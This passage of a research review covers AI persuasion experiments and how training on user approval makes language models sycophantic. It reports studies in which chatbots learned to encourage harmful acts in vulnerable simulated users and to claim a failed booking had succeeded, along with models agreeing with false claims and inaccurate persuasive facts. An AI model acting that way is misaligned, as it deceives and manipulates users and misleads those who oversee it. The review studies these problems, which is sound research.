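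Even then, the topic often mattered more than the reader. Almost everybody tended to prefer the outgoing version of an advert for a music festival and the warm version of an appeal for disaster relief. A matching effect, where one group prefers a version more strongly than another group does, therefore doesn't show that each reader should get a different message. If extraverts averaged 8.5 in favour of the outgoing festival advert and introverts averaged 7, on an 11-point scale with a neutral midpoint of 6, the 1.5-point gap would count as a matching effect. But introverts would still prefer the outgoing advert, so giving them the quiet version would make the advertising worse.

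### Why the results differ

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results on AI persuasion vary widely between studies, and called for systematic tests of personalisation. For single messages, much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare the tailored message with. In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, correctly tailored messages were on average 1.71 points more persuasive than wrongly tailored ones but 1.37 points less persuasive than general ones. Neither difference was significant, but if the study had left out the general message, tailoring would have looked helpful instead of slightly harmful.

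The choice of trait probably also matters, though these studies don't show that psychological data always works better than demographics. The second donation experiment found a gain from tailoring to four demographic and social characteristics. Matz's team tailored messages about two products to the same personality traits in the same people, and found a clear gain only for the trip to Rome. The trip may leave more room for tailoring than the other product, a pair of trainers, because it can offer crowded bars to one traveller and quiet churches to another, while trainers do much the same for both. A direct test of the two kinds of data would randomly assign people to a general message, one fitted to their demographics or one fitted to their personality, and measure their opinions on the same scale.

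Mistakes in the profile can cancel out a real benefit. Call the gain from a correct profile *g*, the loss from a wrong one *c*, and the share of profiles that are correct *p*, with both effects measured against a general message. The average added effect of tailoring is then:

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Personalised messages persuade better than a general one only if *p*, the share of profiles that are correct, is greater than *c* / (*g* + *c*), where *g* is the gain from a correct profile and *c* is the loss from a wrong one. If a correct profile adds 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, at least 75% of profiles must be correct for personalised messages to do as well as the general one. A system that is right 70% of the time would do 0.2 points worse on average than sending everybody the general message.

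The experiments give very different values for this sum. In the second donation experiment, a wrong profile barely reduced donations, so tailoring would have helped even with a very unreliable profile. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, a wrong profile reduced the message's effect by about 3 points and a correct one did not increase it, so even perfect data would not have helped. Both estimates of the harm from a wrong profile could be too high for everyday use. The donation study reversed the reader's characteristics as far as it could, whereas a real profile might get someone's age right and only their religion wrong.

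A language model can also tailor a message badly from an accurate profile. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may lack accurate information about what particular groups believe, or may reduce a varied group to its most common opinion. A message for a Democrat would then address a stereotype, which could put off a Democrat who doesn't fit it. They also suggest that the best argument on an issue may not depend on who is reading. Better models or richer data could correct poor tailoring, but would make little difference if the best argument is the same for everyone.

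Finally, the result can depend on how persuasion is measured. In the second donation experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's tailored and general posts almost identically for persuasiveness, at 4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale, and gave its wrongly tailored posts 4.55. These ratings suggest that tailoring does not help and that wrong tailoring makes a post less persuasive. The donations, averaged over human and AI posts, suggested that tailoring helps and that wrong tailoring does almost no harm.

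El Fraihi and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they showed their adverts to 800 people in a survey. Men, women and young adults most often preferred the general version, although it had done no better than the others on Meta's platforms. Older adults thought that people like themselves would prefer the advert with the adapted tone, but that version had reduced engagement in their age group and done the worst of the three tailored versions.

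All of these results come from models between GPT-3 and GPT-4.5, and newer models may be better at identifying what matters to a particular reader. In their reply to Teeny and Matz, Hackenburg and Margetts stressed that they had never concluded that personalisation doesn't work, and that they expected future experiments to find some advantage. But a better model will also write a better general message, so the added effect of tailoring will grow only if the tailored message improves more than the general one.

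## Does a chatbot persuade better when it knows whom it is talking to?

The writer of a single message can't adjust it after misjudging the reader, which may be one reason Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's tailored political messages were no more persuasive than its general ones. In a conversation, the reader can correct the mistake. If a chatbot assumes that the nurse dislikes the charge on drivers because of the cost, and she replies that she is worried about getting home at six in the morning, it can change its argument. A profile might help it open with the right argument, but if she explains her objection in her first reply, a chatbot without a profile will soon have the same information.

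### Debates against GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reported a large benefit from tailoring. They randomly assigned 900 people in the United States to debate either a human opponent or GPT-4 on one of 30 questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. They also assigned sides at random, regardless of participants' own views. Participants had four minutes to write an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

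In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts "astutely" to choose arguments that would persuade this particular person. The table shows how the odds of agreeing more with the opponent changed, compared with debates between two people who knew nothing about each other:

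| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81% rise is in the odds of agreement, meaning the chance that someone agrees divided by the chance that they don't. If 30% of people who debated a human ended up with a rating of 4 or 5 for their opponent's side, the odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, which corresponds to 44% of people. The rise therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% of people, or that people were 81% more likely to agree with it. Salvi and colleagues also say that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, but this leaves out the cases in which the two were equally persuasive.

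The 81% also combines the effects of having GPT-4 as an opponent and giving it personal facts. In a direct comparison of the two versions of GPT-4, the tailored one was significantly more persuasive (P = 0.04). Dividing the tailored version's odds ratio (1.812) by the other version's (1.219) gives an estimated 49% increase in the odds from tailoring. That estimate is very uncertain because only 150 people debated each version. Working back from the P value gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 117%.

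The figure also doesn't show how far GPT-4 moved people from the opinions they would otherwise have held, because everyone took part in a debate. In a simpler analysis, people moved 0.36 points further towards personalised GPT-4 than towards a human opponent, equivalent to 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. But in every condition except personalised GPT-4, people tended to move towards the side they had argued themselves. Some of GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come from stopping people from persuading themselves of their assigned position.

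The advantage over human opponents was clear for questions on which people tend to hold weak or moderate opinions. For questions that provoke strong opinions, the estimated advantage was +64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%. The experiment was too small to show whether tailoring works less well on such questions.

It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the personal facts. It wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, and a computer analysis found no meaningful difference in style between its tailored and untailored arguments. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different issues instead. With the nurse, for example, it might have argued about hospital staffing rather than congestion. Human opponents gained nothing from the same facts, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to read and use them.

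About three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 realised that it was an AI. People who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent. This fits Tomaino's finding that people argue less with an AI, but some participants may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. Allowing for these guesses reduced personalised GPT-4's advantage over humans only slightly, from 81% to 70%.

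### Three ways of tailoring a political conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues tested tailoring on a far larger scale. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK took part in three experiments in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

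These conversations changed people's opinions more than written messages did. A 200-word message shifted opinions by 6.1 percentage points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations shifted them by 2.9 points more than the message with GPT-4o and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had found no clear advantage for conversation, but its experiments were much smaller.

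The researchers randomly assigned whether the system used information about each participant. When it did, the model's prompt in the first experiment included the participant's rating of the issue and written reasons for it. In the second experiment, the researchers also trained some models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first. Roughly half of these included personal information, so a model could learn to imitate successful tailoring. In the second and third experiments, a reward model chose among possible replies. For some participants, it used their rating and reasons and nine other details, such as their age, party and trust in AI.

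Averaged over all these methods, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an untailored effect of 8.5, making the chatbots about 5% more persuasive. With so many participants, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the average benefit of these methods is also unlikely to be large.

The average combines 11 estimates for different experiments, models and kinds of training, which range from −0.20 to +0.94 points. Several of their confidence intervals extend above 1 point, so tailoring could have helped somewhat more in particular settings. It may help more when a reward model chooses the replies. The four estimates from that set-up average about 0.67 points when weighted by precision, compared with 0.36 for the other seven. But a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the set-up made no difference.

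### Choosing replies and supplying facts

The reward model could also make a chatbot more persuasive without any personal information. The researchers cut earlier conversations off after the first turn, the second turn and so on, and trained the model to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. They also trained it to predict what the user would write next, whether they would give the latest message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy. These extra tasks helped to stop the model from fitting the training conversations too closely.

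At each turn, the reward model then picked the best of 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the third experiment. If the nurse said the charge was unfair, the candidates might include an explanation of the exemptions for night staff, a description of what happened in a different city, and a question about her journey.

For two open-source models, choosing replies in this way added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. The effect of the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the models to imitate persuasive conversations made no clear difference.

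The reward model helped commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 much less. It added only 0.6 points to an average effect of 9.8, little more than tailoring did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models' replies vary less, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The developers' own training can matter a great deal, however. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points.

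A simple instruction also had a larger effect than tailoring. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, the most basic of which was to be as persuasive as possible. The table compares the other seven with it:

| Instruction to the model | Difference from the basic instruction (points) |
|---|---|
| Lead with new facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Use any mixture of the other strategies | +1.37 |
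| Argue like a parliamentary debater | +1.26 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Tell stories about people's experiences | −0.02 |
| Appeal to the user's moral values | −0.78 |
| Draw out the user's views before arguing | −1.53 |

The two least successful instructions were forms of tailoring, in which the model had to find out during the conversation what the user thought or valued and fit its case to the answer. Both made the chatbot less persuasive than the basic instruction did. One reason may be that getting to know the user took the place of giving evidence. Under these two instructions, the models averaged 1 to 2.5 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 8 to 22 under the instruction to use facts. The researchers add that people may find an AI less empathic than a human, so the result doesn't show that listening fails when a person does it.

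Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. They estimate that density explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested, and 75% among models trained by commercial developers.

Still, the number of claims is only part of the explanation. The reward model led the open-source models to make about 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, these would account for only 0.35 of the 2.3 points it added, so the replies it chose must also have been better in other ways. An instruction to use evidence can also make an answer clearer, more confident or better organised, any of which might help persuade someone.

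The added facts were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers also told one model to make information up. This did not make it significantly more persuasive, but it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether false claims persuade people.

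A chatbot that combined the most persuasive model, training, instruction and use of personal data would shift people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Personal data would contribute to the shift, but the experiments suggest that most of the shift would remain without it.

### Tailoring that only looked effective

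Facts also mattered in conversations about elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the conversations increased support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effects were roughly three times as large in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. Science in Poland reports that preventing the chatbot from citing facts in the Polish experiment cut its effect by 78%.

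Yazan and colleagues report that Lin's team instructed chatbots to fit their arguments to each person's stated political preferences. When the team analysed the conversations from three experiments afterwards, personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment in which some people received untailored answers, and found no significant difference between the groups.

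An analysis of finished conversations can mislead because the user influences how much a chatbot tailors its answers. Suppose that talkative people shift their views by 4 points and quiet people by 2, whether or not the answers are tailored. Talkative people give the chatbot more information, so it tailors its answers in 80% of conversations with them and 20% of conversations with quiet people. If there are equal numbers of both, the average shift is 3.6 points in tailored conversations and 2.4 in untailored ones, so tailoring seems to add 1.2 points even though it has no effect.

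A referee raised this kind of objection in the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of the paper. The referee noted that observing which strategies a chatbot used gives only correlational evidence, and asked for an experiment that assigned them at random. The fourth experiment could have missed a gain of half a point, but it shows why the apparent success of tailoring in the first three is weak evidence that tailoring works.

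### When personal references got in the way

Participants in these political experiments usually had an opinion before the conversation started. Yazan and colleagues studied what tailoring does when people have no opinion yet, as when they ask a chatbot about something unfamiliar. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

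The assistant made the same arguments to everyone. Some people also got analogies from their own lives, and the tone was either neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. The neutral assistant without personal analogies reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either personal analogies or warmth made the assistant about 7 points less effective on a 0 to 100 scale. With both, it came within 4 points of the version with neither, a gap that chance could explain.

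Yazan and colleagues offer several possible reasons why personal references failed on their own. Analogies with someone's job are irrelevant to a flood budget, and irrelevant material can weaken a good argument. The nurse, for instance, might concentrate on working out how a flood barrier resembles a hospital ward. References to her life might also seem out of place in an otherwise impersonal answer, which could explain why they did less harm when the assistant was warm.

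She might also notice that the assistant was trying to win her over, because it introduced its explanations with "Let me explain it based on your background in", followed by her field. The researchers had also told participants in the tailored groups that the assistant would use their personal details. The experiment therefore tested tailoring that people knew about, and a chatbot that chose a suitable example without saying why might be more persuasive.

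The loss may also be smaller than 7 points, because small experiments that just reach statistical significance, as this one did, tend to overestimate effects. This experiment could reliably detect only effects about a third larger than those it found.

None of this made a detectable difference to what people decided. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. The experiment had no group that reconsidered the decision without an assistant, but reconsidering alone would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided shift. The choice had no consequences for the participants, so they may have given up their first answer more easily than they would in real life.

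Personal references and warmth also did not change how much people trusted the assistant. That counts against the idea that a familiar setting makes an argument persuasive by making its source seem trustworthy. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI were more likely to follow the assistant's advice, although they trusted its competence less.

### Why the experiments disagree

The table sets out the comparisons between tailored and untailored chatbots:

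| Experiment | What the tailored chatbot used | Added effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Odds about 49% higher |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other details | +0.43 points |
| Lin and colleagues | Stated political preferences | No significant difference |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies or hobbies | About −7 points with a neutral tone |

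Only the first of these results suggests a large benefit. In Salvi's main analysis, which uses a logarithmic scale, personalised GPT-4's advantage over plain GPT-4 is about two thirds of its advantage over humans. If the same proportion held in the simpler analysis, where the advantage over humans is 9 percentage points, the gain from personalisation would be 6 points, 14 times what Hackenburg's team found.

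Much of that gap could be due to chance. With 150 people debating each version of GPT-4, tailoring had to raise the odds by about 46% to reach statistical significance, so Salvi's experiment could detect only a large effect. The lower end of its confidence interval, a 2% rise in the odds, corresponds to about 0.3 percentage points. Both experiments are therefore compatible with a true effect of around half a percentage point, although Salvi's result would then be a considerable overestimate.

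Tailoring may really have helped more in the debates than in Hackenburg's experiments. Debaters argued for randomly assigned sides, so their messages revealed little about what they believed, and the six facts may have been GPT-4's best guide to their views. In Hackenburg's experiments, people gave their own views over several turns, and even a chatbot without a profile could respond to their objections. If so, the nurse's profile would be most useful in her first exchange with a chatbot, and less useful once she had explained her position. Researchers could test this by ending some conversations after one turn and others after seven, with and without a profile.

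Differences in the quality of the personal information don't explain the pattern well. Teeny and Matz argued that a few demographic facts are too crude for tailoring to work, yet Salvi and colleagues found the largest benefit using facts of that kind. Hackenburg's team gave their models people's own reasons for their opinions, which is much closer to what Teeny and Matz recommend, and gained less than a point. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle that argument, but they show that richer information doesn't guarantee a larger effect.

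How a chatbot uses personal information may matter more than whether it has it. For example, comparing an issue to nursing doesn't give a nurse a better reason to change her mind. For political conversations, the best current estimate of the added effect of personalisation is Hackenburg's half a point, because it comes from by far the largest experiments and covers many models and issues.

### Would people have these conversations?

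These experiments paid people to talk to a chatbot about a subject the researchers had chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their findings. Long conversations full of facts persuade people best, but it is unclear how many people would choose to have one. The researchers cite work by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, which suggests that the most persuasive conditions may also be the hardest to create outside a survey.

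If a chatbot moves people by 10 points but only 3% of voters discuss an election with it, the average shift among all voters is 0.3 points. Tailoring that adds 0.43 points to each conversation would raise this average by about 0.01 points, while persuading another 3% of voters to have the conversation would double it to 0.6.

Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than 1 percentage point, and think chatbots could become much more influential than conventional campaign media. But they point out that voters hear many competing messages and can ignore a source they don't like. The comparison with advertising also needs care, because moving 2 points on a scale of support is different from changing a vote. A referee of Lin's paper noted that someone who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint.

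Another referee suspected that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. If so, the experiments would overestimate its influence on everyone else. They could also underestimate it. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with an ordinary task has no such warning and may be less critical of what it tells them.

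Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even if the exact effect sizes don't carry over to other people, their ranking probably does, so facts should still matter more than tailoring. They base this on earlier research, which found that effects in paid online samples correlate strongly with those in nationally representative ones. The inference is reasonable for people who have already started a conversation, but it doesn't explain what makes them start one.

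Tailoring might matter more at that earlier stage. If a chatbot remembers the nurse's shifts and gives her useful answers about buses, she may consult it more often and eventually ask it about the charge on drivers. None of these experiments could detect this influence. To measure it, researchers would need to switch memory on or off at random for ordinary users, then record over several months how often they raise political questions and whether their opinions change.

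## Why does training on user approval make models agree with their users?

Sycophancy like that of the chatbot that simply took the nurse's side about the charge on drivers is common in models trained on people's approval. Even a slight human preference for agreement can cause it, because the usual training method can turn that preference into a model that almost always agrees.

### From comparisons to a score

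A reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which one people will pick. A widely used formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap into a probability. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, then:

- probability that people pick A = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If people pick A with probability *p*, the gap between the two scores must be ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Suppose raters choose between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user, and pick the agreeable one 60% of the time. The agreeable answer's score is then higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405.

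If developers then adjusted the language model to pursue the score alone, it might drift into odd text that happens to score well, so they also penalise it for moving away from its starting point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the quantity to maximise as:

- average score − *β* × distance from the starting model

Here *β* is the penalty weight. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have shifted. The problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to work out when training increases agreement:

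- new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(score / *β*) / *Z*

*Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1.

### How a slight preference grows

Suppose the nurse wrongly believes that hospital staff on nights must pay the charge, and the model can either agree with her or correct her. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.405 / 0.1), which is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. A model that began at even odds ends up agreeing about 98% of the time, although raters preferred agreement only 60% of the time. The table shows how the result depends on the penalty weight and on how often the model agreed before training:

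| Agreement before training | After, *β* = 1 | After, *β* = 0.5 | After, *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.2% | 5% |

When the model starts out equally likely to agree with the user or correct them, a penalty weight of 1 reproduces the raters' preference, and smaller weights exaggerate it. A model that almost always gives the correct facts before this training has little agreement to amplify. Whether training raises or lowers agreement depends on which answer the raters prefer. If they had picked the correction 60% of the time, the same training would have cut agreement from 50% to about 2%.

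The example assumes that people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, that the reward model has learned them perfectly from unlimited data, and that training reaches the exact solution. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and real training only approximates the solution. The example also allows only two answers, but a model can agree or disagree in many ways, some of which people like much more than others.

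Shapira and colleagues show that this variety can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 95% of agreeable answers score −0.1 and the other 5% score 1. Agreeable answers score slightly lower than corrections on average, so training with a very large penalty weight would make them slightly rarer. But with a weight of 0.1, training would favour the few high-scoring agreeable answers so strongly that a model that initially agreed half the time would agree more than 99% of the time.

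### Do raters prefer agreement?

Users probably give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Dohnány and colleagues point to confirmation bias and to motivated reasoning, in which people argue their way to a comforting conclusion. Being told you are right feels good when you rate the answer, whether or not it helps you later.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. They used 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers estimated how well each feature predicted which answer raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen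 by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The agreeable answers were unusually strong because the researchers had selected them from thousands of attempts.

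Using that reward model had mixed effects. As training progressed, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback to match whether users liked a text and repeated their mistakes. But when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before this phase of training, so training on approval can't be the only cause.

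A later Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), casts more doubt on the idea that raters simply reward flattery. It separated appropriate agreement from agreement with claims that should have been challenged. In Anthropic's data, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In Community Alignment, which collected ratings in five countries, the two figures were almost equal.

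Raters' preference for the more agreeable answer was often largest when the user was right. When the user made a false claim about morals or relationships, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference seems to depend heavily on who rates the answers and what developers ask them to judge.

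Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreeable answers weak, but a weak preference can have a large effect after training. In Anthropic's data, when one answer in a pair was more agreeable, raters chose it about 59% of the time, almost the same as in the worked example. Much of that agreement was deserved, but a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general and reward agreement with false claims too. The researchers did not train models on these datasets, so their results can't show how often this happens.

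Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on factual questions to which they had added a wrong suggestion from the user. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeable answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. Training on approval can therefore make a model more sycophantic on a large minority of questions while making it more honest on most.

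They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false claims. It subtracts a fixed amount, which would be 0.405 in the nurse's case, from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. To apply it, developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement during training, including when it is only implied.

### When users do the rating

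Shapira and colleagues suspect that the preference for agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will think an answer that agrees with it is correct. They haven't tested this, but a chatbot's thumbs-up button collects ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the users who gave approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one set of conversations, these simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and only 2% of them approved when it encouraged them. After training, the chatbot encouraged that 2% and gave the others suitable advice. It could tell them apart by background notes that described some users as dependent and easily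 convinced, although chatbots also learned to target users when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible.

Such a small group can matter partly because the mathematical solution applies to each prompt separately, and notes about the user are part of the prompt. Encouraging the 2% of users therefore raises the average score without lowering the score for anyone else. Standard tests of sycophancy missed the change because they didn't contain the cues that set it off.

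Attempts to prevent such behaviour sometimes made it subtler. In another set-up, a chatbot learned to claim it had booked a trip when the booking had failed. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, so the experiment shows what training on feedback could produce, but not how often this happens. Later evidence partly supports its findings. Across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it. Models can evidently vary their agreement according to cues about the user, but the comparison doesn't show that feedback training taught them to do this, or that they manipulate anyone.

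On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

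OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A modest change in the balance between the two rewards can make a model agree much more often. Suppose the main reward is 0.3 higher for correcting the nurse, and the reward from users' ratings is 0.405 higher for agreeing with her. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and even starting odds, a model trained on 70% main reward and 30% user ratings agrees 29% of the time. With a 50:50 mixture, it agrees 63% of the time.

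OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. User approval was the same kind of evidence that had helped cause the sycophancy, so it was poorly suited to revealing it. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not report the effect of each change separately, so the user ratings probably contributed to the problem but have not been shown to be its only cause.

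### Agreement without human raters

Some developers use another language model as the judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small models trained on such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite criteria. The difference is modest, even though the researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the difference was sometimes reversed.

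A friendly tone can have a larger effect, even without a reward. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies and tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

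On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.) The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but anger and happiness made no clear difference. When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher. A user who feels low and is mistaken about a medicine may therefore be less likely to get a correction from a chatbot designed to be warm.

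Training alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and these made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. The warm models scored about as well as before on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test, so they hadn't generally become less capable. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it to be, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

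Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may pick up the link from human writing, where people often soften the truth to be kind. If so, developers could train models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. The researchers did not test this remedy.

### What memory and long conversations add

A model's tendency to agree can also change after training, depending on its prompt. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, and then gave five models either a student's past conversations or a memory profile drawn from them. The models answered questions about ten personal conflicts, taken from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person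 was in the wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the conversations it was based on. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and a model may follow that instruction by agreeing with the user. Even unrelated conversations with no information about the student raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

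Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these influences more fully, using invented users and 3,298 test messages. Placing the user's own profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. Another user's profile made little difference. A long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered agreement by 1.5 points. When a long conversation came between the profile and the message, the increase was only 2.4 to 3.5 points.

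How well the profile fits the user therefore seems to matter more than the amount of text. The effects were smaller than in the student experiment, perhaps because the tests differed, since a model can challenge a false claim and still avoid telling someone that they behaved badly. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### How models compare

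The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Without a profile, rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%, with some Claude models close to zero, so modern training doesn't inevitably make models agree with false claims often. The newest models tested were Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released newer ones, so the comparison doesn't rank the models people use in December 2026.

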